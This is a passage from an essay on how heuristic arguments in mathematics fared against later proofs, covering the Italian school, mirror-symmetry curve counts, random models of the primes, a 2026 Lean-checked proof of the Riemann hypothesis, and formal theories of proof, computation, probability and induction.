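De Toffoli and Fontanari attribute the late Italian school's failure to its standard for accepting proofs, which no longer ensured rigour. Its members found mistakes, as Severi did in 1921, but their replacement proofs were also faulty. Severi's position made matters worse because it allowed him to publish and teach doubtful results. He was the only mathematician in Mussolini's Accademia d'Italia and became president for life of a national institute he had founded. In 1938 Italy's racial laws removed Enriques, Segre and other Jewish mathematicians from their posts. Enriques later complained that he had not been allowed to add a correction to his 1942 paper, although Severi had been allowed to add a note claiming a more general theorem.

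Mathematicians outside Italy did most of the repair. Oscar Zariski, who had studied under Castelnuovo, published a book on the school's theory of surfaces in 1935 and then began rebuilding its foundations with abstract algebra. André Weil's *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* (1946) defined intersection multiplicities over any field, partly because Weil needed them to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. At the 1954 congress, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi's lecture so often that he could not finish it. Jean-Pierre Serre introduced methods from topology in the 1950s, and Grothendieck's theory of schemes replaced Weil's foundations in the 1960s. The rebuilding took about 30 years, and longer for parts of intersection theory.

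### Curves on the quintic threefold

A quintic threefold is the set of solutions, up to scale, of a general equation of degree 5 in five variables. It has three complex dimensions, or six real ones, and string theorists use it as a possible shape for the six hidden dimensions their theory requires. The problem is to count the rational curves on it, which are curves traced by setting each variable equal to a polynomial in a parameter t. The degree d of a curve is the degree of these polynomials.

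Another argument from general position, counting unknowns, suggests that there are finitely many rational curves of each degree d. The five polynomials of degree d that describe a curve have 5d + 5 coefficients. Rescaling all the polynomials together, or changing the parameter in any of three independent ways, gives the same curve, so only 5d + 1 unknowns remain. Substituting the polynomials into the quintic equation gives a polynomial of degree 5d, whose 5d + 1 coefficients must all be zero, so there are as many conditions as unknowns.

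Nineteenth-century geometers found that there are 2,875 lines, and in 1986 Sheldon Katz counted 609,250 conics. In 1991 the physicists Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes gave a formula for every degree. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, gives the function they used, in which n_d is the number of curves of degree d:

K(q) = 5 + Σ n_d d³ q^d/(1 − q^d), summed over d = 1, 2, 3, ...

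In string theory, this function comes from a path integral over all the ways a string can move through the quintic. Physicists had found heuristically that strings behave identically on a second space, the mirror. The quintic has one parameter for its size and 101 for its shape, and the mirror has 101 for its size and one for its shape. A hard sum over curves on the quintic therefore becomes a function of the mirror's single shape parameter z, which one can calculate with ordinary integrals:

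K = 5 (d ln z/d ln q)³ / [(1 − 3125z) y(z)²]

Here y(z) is the sum of (5n)!/(n!)⁵ zⁿ over n = 0, 1, 2, ..., which begins 1 + 120z, and a second integral gives ln q = ln z + 770z + .... To first order, the factor 1/(1 − 3125z) contributes 3,125q, the factor 1/y² contributes −240q and the cube contributes −2,310q. These add up to 575q, so K = 5(1 + 575q + ...) = 5 + 2,875q + ..., and the coefficient of q is the number of lines. The coefficient of q² is 4,876,875. Subtracting the 2,875 that the lines contribute and dividing by 2³ gives 609,250, the number of conics.

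For degree 3 the formula gives 317,206,375. The mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had used a conventional method, carried out by computer, and got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times as large. Many mathematicians doubted the physicists' result, which rested on an unproved equivalence. In July 1991, Ellingsrud and Strømme found a mistake in their program, and after correcting it they also got 317,206,375.

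This was much better evidence than the first two numbers, which the physicists already knew before their calculation. It also helped that every n_d they calculated was a whole number, even though the formula requires dividing by d³. *Geometry and physics* (Atiyah, Dijkgraaf and Hitchin, 2010) lists the first ten values, the last of which has 30 digits.

### The proofs and the wider conjectures

In 1994 Maxim Kontsevich used the symmetries of the four-dimensional space that contains the quintic to replace the sum over curves with a sum over simple diagrams. Alexander Givental published a proof of the whole formula using this approach in 1996. Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau, who considered Givental's proof incomplete, published their own in 1997. Neither proof uses strings or path integrals, so they prove the physicists' conclusion without justifying their method.

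They also required a more careful definition of the numbers. The theorem proves the formula for Gromov–Witten invariants, which are well defined even if some quintic contains infinitely many curves of a given degree. In degree 10 the formula's value exceeds the actual number of curves by 105,606,000, because it includes double covers of degree-5 curves that cross themselves.

Other predictions have taken longer to prove. In 1993 physicists predicted the corresponding counts for curves of genus 1, which have the topology of a doughnut's surface. Aleksey Zinger published a proof in 2009.

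The claim that spaces come in mirror pairs is much broader than any of these formulas. Quintics belong to a class called Calabi–Yau spaces, and in its simplest form the claim is that every Calabi–Yau space has a mirror, also Calabi–Yau, with the numbers of size and shape parameters exchanged. Taken literally, this is false, because some Calabi–Yau spaces have a shape that cannot vary. Their mirrors would have no size parameter, but every Calabi–Yau space has at least one, since it can be enlarged or shrunk.

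In 1994, Kontsevich proposed a more precise version, homological mirror symmetry, which equates a system of geometric objects on one space with a system of algebraic objects on the other. Nick Sheridan proved it for the quintic in a paper published in 2015, and in 2024 he and four colleagues extended the proof to a large class of mirror pairs. The SYZ conjecture, proposed in 1996, describes how to take a space apart and rebuild the pieces into its mirror. Quanta Magazine's *Three Decades Later, Mystery Numbers Explained* reported in 2018 that Sheridan and others had used this picture to explain, in many cases, why values of the Riemann zeta function keep appearing in mirror calculations. The wider conjectures count as partly formalized because these theorems cover only particular families of spaces.

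### Why one method was easier to check

| Claim | Proposed | Settled | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Theorem, proof by calculus | 1904 | 1910 | 6 years |
| Fundamental Theorem, algebraic proof | 1904 | about 1960 | about 56 years |
| Severi's claim about zero-cycles | 1934 | 1968 (refuted) | 34 years |
| Rational curves on the quintic | 1991 | 1996 | 5 years |
| Genus-1 curves on the quintic | 1993 | 2009 | 16 years |

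Severi's arguments were more rigorous than those of Candelas and his colleagues, who relied on a path integral that nobody could define. But the physicists predicted specific numbers, and others could calculate some of them by an unrelated method. The disagreement over degree 3 lasted only months, even though the mathematicians had made the mistake. Severi claimed only that some number n exists for each surface. No single calculation could refute that, because a larger n might always have worked, so Mumford had to prove that every n fails.

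Even a claim that gives a definite number is hard to check if nobody has another way to find that number. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a cone. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

Rickles argues that successes like the curve counts also support string theory as physics. He also discusses an objection from the physicist Lee Smolin, who points out that Lord Kelvin's false theory that atoms are knots in the ether led to the mathematical theory of knots. The objection weakens the curve counts as evidence about nature, but they are still evidence that the physicists' way of calculating gives correct mathematics.

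### Whether unproved claims help or harm

In July 1993, before anyone had proved the quintic formula, Arthur Jaffe, who had helped construct φ⁴ theory rigorously, and the topologist Frank Quinn proposed rules for speculative mathematics. They wanted authors to label unproved work clearly, and mathematicians to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. Otherwise, they argued, the person who announces a result takes the credit, nobody has a reason to write out the proof, and newcomers can't tell which results they can build on. They cited the Italian school as one of their cautionary examples.

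Atiyah (1994), in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that mathematicians should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments but objected that the proposal as a whole would make mathematics old before its time. New ideas are often dubious at first. Leonhard Euler, for example, obtained correct results from wildly divergent series. Atiyah also pointed out that mathematicians had since proved many of the physicists' results by other methods, which was a reason to trust the original heuristic arguments. On credit, he cited William Hodge, whose proof of his main theorem was faulty. Others repaired it, but mathematicians still honour Hodge for the idea.

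Weil criticised the Italians, but he had taken a similar view in 1946, when he wrote that strict rigour can do great harm while mathematicians are opening up a new field. The passage opens Brigaglia's *The Creation and Persistence of National Schools*.

William Thurston, whom Jaffe and Quinn had criticised by name, replied that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs are only one way to achieve it. In the 1970s he had proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the subject, because few of them could follow his proofs and they expected him to solve the remaining problems. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching his way of thinking and left more theorems for others to prove. Armand Borel, in the same collection as Atiyah, suspected that a lack of full proofs was harming Thurston's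 programme as it had harmed Italian geometry. Grigori Perelman proved the programme's central conjecture in 2002–03.

The curve counts are also evidence against Jaffe and Quinn's fear that announcing a result removes the incentive to prove it, since two teams competed to prove the formula. Their worry about newcomers fits the Italian case better, because mathematicians spent decades working out which of Severi's theorems they could use. But labels probably would not have prevented this. The historian Jeremy Gray, also replying in 1994, pointed out that the hard case is an honest mistake, where both author and referee believe that a result is proved. Candelas and his colleagues knew that they had no proof, as did their readers, but Severi thought he had proved his theorems and would have labelled his work as rigorous.

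## Random models of the prime numbers

Like Candelas and his colleagues, number theorists who argue heuristically know they have no proof, but they can compare their answers with calculations. In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed a random set that imitates the primes, which let them use probability theory to predict almost anything about the primes. Mathematicians have since proved some predictions of this kind and refuted others, but they have made very little progress on the one Cramér cared about most.

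### Cramér's model and the largest gaps

Cramér's random set contains each whole number n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others, so its density matches that of the primes. If the random set has a property with probability 1, the model predicts that the primes have it too.

Cramér used the model to predict the longest gaps between consecutive primes. Near x, the chance that the random set misses k numbers in a row is

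(1 − 1/ln x)ᵏ ≈ e^{−k/ln x}

For k = c(ln x)², this is e^{−c ln x}, or x^{−c}. The sum of x^{−c} over every starting point x is finite if c is above 1 and infinite if c is below 1. So gaps longer than c(ln x)² should occur only finitely often when c is above 1 and infinitely often when c is below 1. The largest gaps near x should therefore be about (ln x)² long, which is 1,718 when x is 10¹⁸.

The gaps found in computer searches of all the primes up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ fit this prediction fairly well. Among primes above 7, the largest gap relative to the prediction is 1,132, which follows the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371 and is 0.92 times (ln x)².

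The theorems are much weaker than Cramér's prediction. In 1920 he showed that the Riemann hypothesis would limit the gaps to a constant times √x ln x. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis makes that limit unconditional, but near 10¹⁸ it is still in the tens of billions. Kevin Ford, Ben Green, Sergei Konyagin, James Maynard and Terence Tao proved in a 2018 paper that some gaps exceed the average gap, ln x, by a factor that tends to infinity. That factor grows more slowly than ln ln x, while Cramér's prediction implies that the factor for the largest gaps grows like ln x.

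### Maier's theorem

The model also predicts how many primes lie in a short interval. For any fixed λ above 2, an interval of length (ln x)^λ just after x contains on average m = (ln x)^{λ−1} members of the random set. The chance that the count differs from m by more than a small fraction δ of m is at most about e^{−δ²m/3}. Since m grows faster than ln x, this chance shrinks faster than any power of 1/x, and its sum over all x is finite. So in the model, only finitely many of these intervals miss the average by more than the fraction δ.

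Atle Selberg showed in 1943 that, if the Riemann hypothesis holds, the primes match this prediction for almost all x. But Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that it fails infinitely often. For every λ there is a fixed δ > 0 such that infinitely many intervals contain at least 1 + δ times the predicted number of primes, and infinitely many others contain at most 1 − δ times that number.

Maier found the exceptions just after multiples of Q, the product of all the primes up to some bound z.

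1. Make a table in which each row is a short interval rQ + 1, rQ + 2, ..., rQ + y, and r runs over a long range of whole numbers. Column j then contains the numbers rQ + j.
2. If j shares a prime factor with Q, every number in its column has that factor too, so the column contains no primes. The other columns all contain about the same number of primes, by a theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions.
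3. The total therefore depends on how many of the numbers from 1 to y have no prime factor up to z. If there are fewer than one would expect, the whole table has too few primes, and so does at least one of its rows.

If divisibility by different primes were independent, the number of integers up to y with no prime factor up to z would be about y multiplied by (1 − 1/p) for each prime p up to z. Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the product of these factors is close to e^{−γ}/ln z, where γ = 0.577... is Euler's constant. When z is √y, the estimate is therefore 2e^{−γ}y/ln y, or about 1.12y/ln y. But the integers up to y with no prime factor up to √y are 1 and the primes between √y and y, and by the prime number theorem there are about y/ln y of those. For y = 10¹², the independence estimate is 40.6 billion and the true number is 37.6 billion, which is 7 percent lower. The difference tends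 to 11 percent as y grows.

In Maier's table ln x is a fixed multiple of z, so this case corresponds to intervals of length about (ln x)². Other lengths give different errors, such as an excess of 1 percent near λ = 2.76. As λ grows, the error shrinks quickly but keeps changing sign. A long interval with too many primes must contain a shorter one with too many, so errors in both directions occur for every λ.

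The independence assumption holds exactly for small primes over any Q consecutive numbers, where Q is the product of those primes, because every combination of remainders occurs exactly once. An interval of length y covers only a tiny part of that cycle. Cramér's model treats every starting point alike, so it cannot represent the unusual stretches that follow multiples of Q.

### Corrected models

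In 1995 Andrew Granville revised Cramér's model by first removing the multiples of primes up to some bound z, then choosing at random from the remaining numbers with a higher probability, so that the density still matches that of the primes. This changes the prediction for gaps. Suppose z is a small fraction of ln x, and Q is the product of the primes up to z. For very large x, a stretch of length y close to (ln x)² just after a multiple of Q has only about 0.89 times the usual number of candidates, so the chance that none of them is prime is about e^{−0.89y/ln x} instead of e^{−y/ln x}. The number of such stretches up to x is x to a power close to 1, so the longest gaps should reach at least (ln x)²/0.89, which is 2e^{−γ}(ln x)², or about 1.12(ln x)².

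The record ratio of 0.92 is poor evidence for Cramér's 1 over Granville's 1.12, even though it is closer to 1. Granville's correction comes from a shortfall in candidates that does not appear at the lengths computers have searched. For y = 10,000, which is longer than any gap in the searched range, the independence estimate is 1,203 candidates and the true number is 1,205.

William Banks, Ford and Tao published a model in 2023 based entirely on divisibility. For each prime p, they pick a remainder at random and delete every number that leaves that remainder when divided by p. Only the primes up to about n^{0.56} can delete n, a cutoff that makes the density of survivors 1/ln n. They proved that, with probability 1, this random set obeys Hardy and Littlewood's formulas, which Cramér's does not. They also proved that its largest gaps are at least about 1.12(ln x)². The exact size depends on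 the smallest number of survivors an interval can have when each small prime deletes the numbers with one remainder, which nobody has determined. The known bounds allow gaps that exceed (ln x)² by a slowly growing factor.

### The Mertens conjecture

Maier's theorem overturned a heuristic prediction. With the Mertens conjecture, the heuristic argument was right and the numerical evidence was misleading.

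Let μ(n) be 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise, let it be 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. In 1897 Mertens published a table of M(x) up to x = 10,000 and conjectured that |M(x)| < √x for every x above 1. By 1979 mathematicians had checked this up to x = 7.8 billion and found no x above 200 where |M(x)| was as large as 0.6√x.

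If the signs of μ(n) behaved like coin flips, M(x) would be a random walk, and the conjecture would be false. A random walk of x steps typically ends about √x from its starting point, but its peaks grow like √(x ln ln x), so with probability 1 it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √x. The factor ln ln x is only 3.1 when x is 7.8 billion, so a search of that size is a weak test of whether M(x)/√x stays bounded.

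Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. Their proof does not use random walks. They could assume the Riemann hypothesis, because the conjecture would be false without it. Then M(x)/√x is roughly a sum of waves in ln x, one for each pair of zeros of the zeta function, and the conjecture fails if enough of the waves peak together. Odlyzko and te Riele calculated 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits and used a recent algorithm for finding near-coincidences between whole-number multiples to line up the first 70 or so waves. They showed that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 and falls below −1.009 infinitely often. The proof doesn't give a value of x where the conjecture fails, but János Pintz showed in 1987 that one exists below e^{3.21 × 10⁶⁴}.

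The coin-flip argument correctly predicted that |M(x)| sometimes exceeds √x, but it probably overestimates how large |M(x)| gets. It implies that |M(x)| exceeds √x for about a fifth of all x, yet no search has found a single case. A later heuristic by Steve Gonek and Nathan Ng, which starts from the waves that make up M(x), predicts that the peaks of M(x)/√x grow only like (ln ln ln x)^{5/4}, much more slowly than they would for a random walk.

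### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... for complex numbers s with real part above 1, and it extends naturally to other values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is equivalent to the claim that for every ε above 0, |M(x)| is less than x^{1/2+ε} once x is large enough. Arnaud Denjoy observed in 1931 that random walks satisfy this bound with probability 1.

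Mathematicians had other reasons to believe the hypothesis. They had checked more than 12 trillion zeros by computer. The spacing between zeros closely matches the spacing between eigenvalues of large random matrices, which suggested that the zeros might be eigenvalues of some undiscovered operator. And Weil had proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields in the 1940s.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and they ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein, who ran a separate check, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code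 also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among remainders.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The hard one is an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes and their powers. For the zeta function, the basic sum is

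G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y, summed over n ≤ y

where Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. The proof shows that suitable combinations of such sums stay below x^{1/2+9ε} throughout long windows, from Y to Y^{3/2}, for arbitrarily large Y. In the second stage, this bound rules out zeros with real part above 1/2. Roughly, a zero with real part σ would add a wave of size y^σ to the sum, and since a wave rises as well as falls, an upper bound is enough to exclude it. The last stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function, under which a zero to the left of 1/2 would imply another to the right.

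The proof resembles the finite-field case, and none of these stages treats the primes or the signs μ(n) as random or uses random matrices or an undiscovered operator. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved Weil's bound for many curves in a new way, by constructing a function that vanishes many times over at every point to be counted. Such a function cannot have too many zeros in total, which limits the number of points. Vanishing many times over is defined using derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of about √x theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Of the earlier reasons for belief, the analogy with curves pointed towards the eventual method, unlike the probabilistic arguments.

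The theorem even counts against Cramér's model, since over long ranges the primes are more regular than independent random choices would be. Pintz pointed out in 2007 that, under the Riemann hypothesis, the number of primes up to x typically differs from its predicted value by around √x/ln x, while the model gives √(x/ln x). For x = 10¹⁸, the model's typical difference is 155 million and the actual difference is 22 million.

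Mathematicians do not yet have a readable version of the whole proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released only code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to take some time to digest because it seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers reduces the main inequality to 13 statements but does not prove them. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a shorter derivation that also leaves out the central arithmetic bound.

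Few people expected the proof. In August 2026, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a related result, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that Tao said in October that the problem was beyond current AI, and predicted that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks later. In this case, neither the lack of visible progress nor the judgement of one of the best-informed people in the field was a good guide to how soon a proof would come.

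### Bounded gaps and twin primes

The generalised Riemann hypothesis is still unproven, and it is not known to imply the twin prime conjecture or Hardy and Littlewood's formula. A proof would give precise estimates of how many primes there are up to x and how they divide among remainders, but not of how often x and x + 2 are both prime.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis also does little for the bounded gaps that Zhang and his successors proved. Their method starts with k fixed shifts, chosen so that no prime is certain to divide one of the shifted numbers. It gives each n a larger weight when the k shifted numbers have few small factors. If the weighted average number of primes among them is more than 1, then some n must have at least two. Maynard achieved this with 105 shifts, which fit in a span of 600, and Polymath with 50, which fit in 246. The weights work only if primes up to x are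 evenly distributed among remainders for large enough divisors. The generalised hypothesis would guarantee this for divisors up to about √x, but a 1965 theorem of Enrico Bombieri and Askold Vinogradov proves it on average, which is all the method needs. Zhang's advance was to go beyond √x for some divisors.

The 2026 records extend the same approach. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026) reports that OpenAI's paper credits its proof of 186 to GPT-6 Astra. Su told 韩 that an internal version of the model had reached 240 in August, before Stadlmann published the same figure, and had then moved quickly to 188. The step from 188 to 186 took the most work. Su did not consider the result a major mathematical breakthrough and expected someone to beat it soon.

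The delays below run from the heuristic argument to a proof or disproof of its conclusion.

| Heuristic prediction | Made | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and Littlewood's count of twin primes | 1923 | Unproved (weaker and conditional theorems only) | 103 years so far |
| M(x) stays below x^{1/2+ε}, as a random walk would | 1931 | Vindicated in 2026 | 95 years |
| M(x) exceeds √x somewhere, as a random walk would | 1931 | Vindicated in 1985 | 54 years |
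| The largest prime gaps are about (ln x)² | 1936 | Stalled | 90 years so far |
| All intervals of length (ln x)^λ, with λ above 2, have about the expected number of primes | 1936 | Refuted in 1985 | 49 years |

### How many open problems have a heuristic answer

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. The survey by Christiano and colleagues of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory covers more ordinary ones. They expected to find a convincing argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. Most of the exceptions were not elementary or had arguments that are hard to judge without expertise, and they guessed that a specialist could argue for more than 90 percent. They estimated that Cramér's model justifies about 30 percent of all the conjectures. Another 6 percent or so follow from a heuristic estimate of how many whole-number solutions an equation should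 have.

Maier's theorem need not undermine many of these arguments, because a rough estimate is often enough to support a conjecture. An example is the conjecture that the Fermat numbers, 2^{2ⁿ} + 1, are never prime for n above 4. They are prime for n from 0 to 4 and composite for n from 5 to 32. In Cramér's model, the expected number of primes among all the later ones is about one in three billion. Accounting for the restrictions on their possible factors raises that figure considerably, but it remains so small that an error of 11 percent would not affect the conjecture.

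Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for caution about their percentages. Without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, they could not limit their own bias in judging which arguments were convincing. They also could not measure how often someone can construct an equally convincing argument for a false conclusion. That rate matters more than the percentages to anyone relying on such arguments, but it cannot be estimated from a list of unsolved problems, because the list leaves out every conjecture already proved or refuted. Someone could estimate it by recording heuristic predictions about open problems now and checking them against later proofs.

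## Formal theories of proof, computation, induction and default reasoning

Even if someone proved Hardy and Littlewood's formula, mathematicians would still have no rules for deciding which other heuristic arguments to trust. Such rules would amount to an exact theory of a whole kind of reasoning. Between 1879 and 1936, mathematicians produced such theories for proof, probability and computation. Later attempts for induction, default assumptions and uncertainty about mathematics have been less successful.

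### Proof

Mathematicians wrote proofs for more than two thousand years without defining what a proof was. Readers accepted a step if it seemed to follow from the earlier ones. In 1666 Leibniz proposed a symbolic language in which people could settle arguments by calculation, and in the mid-nineteenth century George Boole worked out the part for "and", "or" and "not". But Boole's system could not handle "for every number there is a larger prime", which combines "every" with "there is".

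Gottlob Frege introduced symbols and rules for such statements in 1879. In the modern version of Frege's definition, a proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. For example, one rule lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". We can check a proof just by comparing the shapes of its formulas, without knowing what they mean.

Frege's later axioms for sets led to a contradiction, but mathematicians could replace those axioms and keep his definition of proof. They accepted the definition partly because it covered the proofs they already wrote. By the 1910s, Ernst Zermelo's axioms for sets and Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica* were broad enough to express essentially all the proofs then in use. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic, the core of the system, needs no further rules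 of proof, because any statement that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms has a formal proof.

Hilbert had hoped for axioms that would settle every mathematical question and an elementary proof that they were consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that both were impossible. If a consistent system includes basic arithmetic and its axioms can be listed mechanically, then there is some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, derives the second result from a later theorem by Martin Löb, which says that if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if φ is provable, then φ", they also prove φ. Let φ be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that 0 = 1 is not provable, which is the same as arithmetic being consistent. So if arithmetic proved its own consistency,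 it would also prove 0 = 1.

These results ended Hilbert's hopes but did not change the definition of proof, which computers now use to check proofs. Checking proofs is simpler than heuristic estimation. Christiano and colleagues point out that a proof checker can return "unknown" until someone supplies a complete proof, and that one proof settles the matter. A heuristic estimator must always return a guess and combine arguments that support opposite conclusions.

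### Computation

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is provable. People had used mechanical procedures since antiquity, such as Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers, and could recognize one without a definition of "mechanical procedure". Anyone who found the procedure Hilbert and Ackermann wanted could also have done without a definition, but proving that no such procedure exists requires one, because the proof has to cover all possible procedures.

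Alan Turing gave a formal definition of computation in 1936 by considering what a clerk does when calculating on paper. The clerk can take in only a few symbols at once and has only finitely many possible states of mind. The symbols the clerk sees and the clerk's current state of mind determine the next step. Turing's machine has a tape divided into squares and a finite table of instructions. At each step it reads one symbol, may replace it, moves one square and may change state.

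In modern form, Turing's argument begins by supposing that some machine H can always determine whether a machine would eventually stop when given its own instructions as input. One could then use H to build a machine D that runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Given its own instructions, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. One can express "this machine stops" as a statement of logic, so the procedure that Hilbert and Ackermann wanted would provide H and cannot exist either.

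Alonzo Church had published the same answer a few months earlier, with a definition based on rules for rewriting expressions. Gödel had given a third definition in 1934, using systems of equations. Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that all three define the same functions. This agreement persuaded many people, because the definitions had started from such different ideas. But Gödel had rejected Church's proposal in 1934, and only Turing's analysis of the clerk convinced him. Nobody can prove that an exact definition matches an informal idea, but in 90 years nobody has found a mechanical procedure that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

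### Probability

Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat calculated probabilities in 1654 by counting equally likely cases. With infinitely many cases, it is often unclear which ones to treat as equally likely. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how often a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from inside the circle.

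Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 begin with a set of outcomes and a collection of events. Each event has a probability of at least 0, and the event containing every outcome has probability 1. If no two events in a sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians could immediately apply the existing theory of areas and volumes, which obey the same rules. The axioms covered infinite sequences of coin tosses and Wiener's Brownian paths as well as dice.

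Bertrand's three answers come from three different choices of P, all of which satisfy the axioms. Kolmogorov made probability exact by leaving out the question of where the probabilities come from. His theory defines independence but has no rule for when to presume it. It also leaves out the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to cases about which one is equally ignorant. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) calls that principle "intuitively self-evident, but historically problematic", and offers an extension of deductive logic in which to formalize it.

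### Carnap's inductive logic and Goodman's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to fill this gap in 1950. In his inductive logic, the logical form of the evidence and the hypothesis would determine how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis, much as logical form determines whether a proof is valid.

Suppose one examines three emeralds, each of which is green or blue. There are eight possible results. If each has probability 1/8, nobody can learn from experience, because after two green emeralds the third is still green with probability 1/2. Carnap instead gave equal probability to each possible number of green emeralds and divided it equally among the results with that number. Three greens then have probability 1/4, and two greens followed by a blue have probability 1/12. After two greens, the probability of a third is

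(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

If the first n emeralds examined are all green, the next is green with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). But the probability that infinitely many emeralds are all green stays at zero, no matter how many have been examined. By 1952 Carnap had also found a family of rules that differ in how quickly they adjust probabilities to evidence, and logic alone gave no reason to choose one over another.

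Nelson Goodman raised a more serious objection in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are grue as well as green. After 98 of them, Carnap's rule gives a 99 percent probability that the next one is green. The same rule applied to "grue" gives a 99 percent probability that the next one is grue. For the first emerald examined after the chosen date, being grue means being blue.

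Carnap replied that the rule was meant only for simple qualities, and that "grue" is not simple because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. If "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the colours exchanged, anyone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green". Deduction does not have this problem, because replacing "green" with "grue" throughout a valid proof leaves it valid. Inductive support depends on more than logical form, and Carnap never found a logical rule for choosing the vocabulary.

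### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer can express. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis ν, which assigns a probability to each string of bits x. The predictor mixes all the hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter programs:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^{−K(ν)} ν(x)

If μ is the true source of the data, the sum contains the term 2^{−K(μ)} μ(x), so ξ(x) is never less than that. A predictor's loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred. Solomonoff's predictor loses at most K(μ) bits more than someone who knew μ from the start, however long the sequence. The choice of language still matters, as Goodman argued, but changing the programming language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. People with different languages will eventually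 make similar predictions, although this may take longer than the time they have.

No computer can run this predictor. If one could, a short program could run the predictor at every step and output whichever bit it rated less likely. The predictor would keep failing on the resulting sequence, yet the theory guarantees that it learns every sequence a computer can generate. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that a computer can approximate the probabilities ever more closely but cannot compute how close it has come. The same problem recurs with an oracle that answers uncomputable questions, because the predictor for all hypotheses that use the oracle cannot be computed even with the oracle.

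Kusum also describes a simple pattern, found by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, that the predictor can fail to learn. Every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits using the predictor's probabilities. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor then assigns a non-negligible probability to the rule failing, although it never does. Kusum proves that a variant does learn such partial rules, which makes the theory more general but no easier to use. The variant uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random when any definite answer would cause a contradiction.

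### The Yale shooting problem

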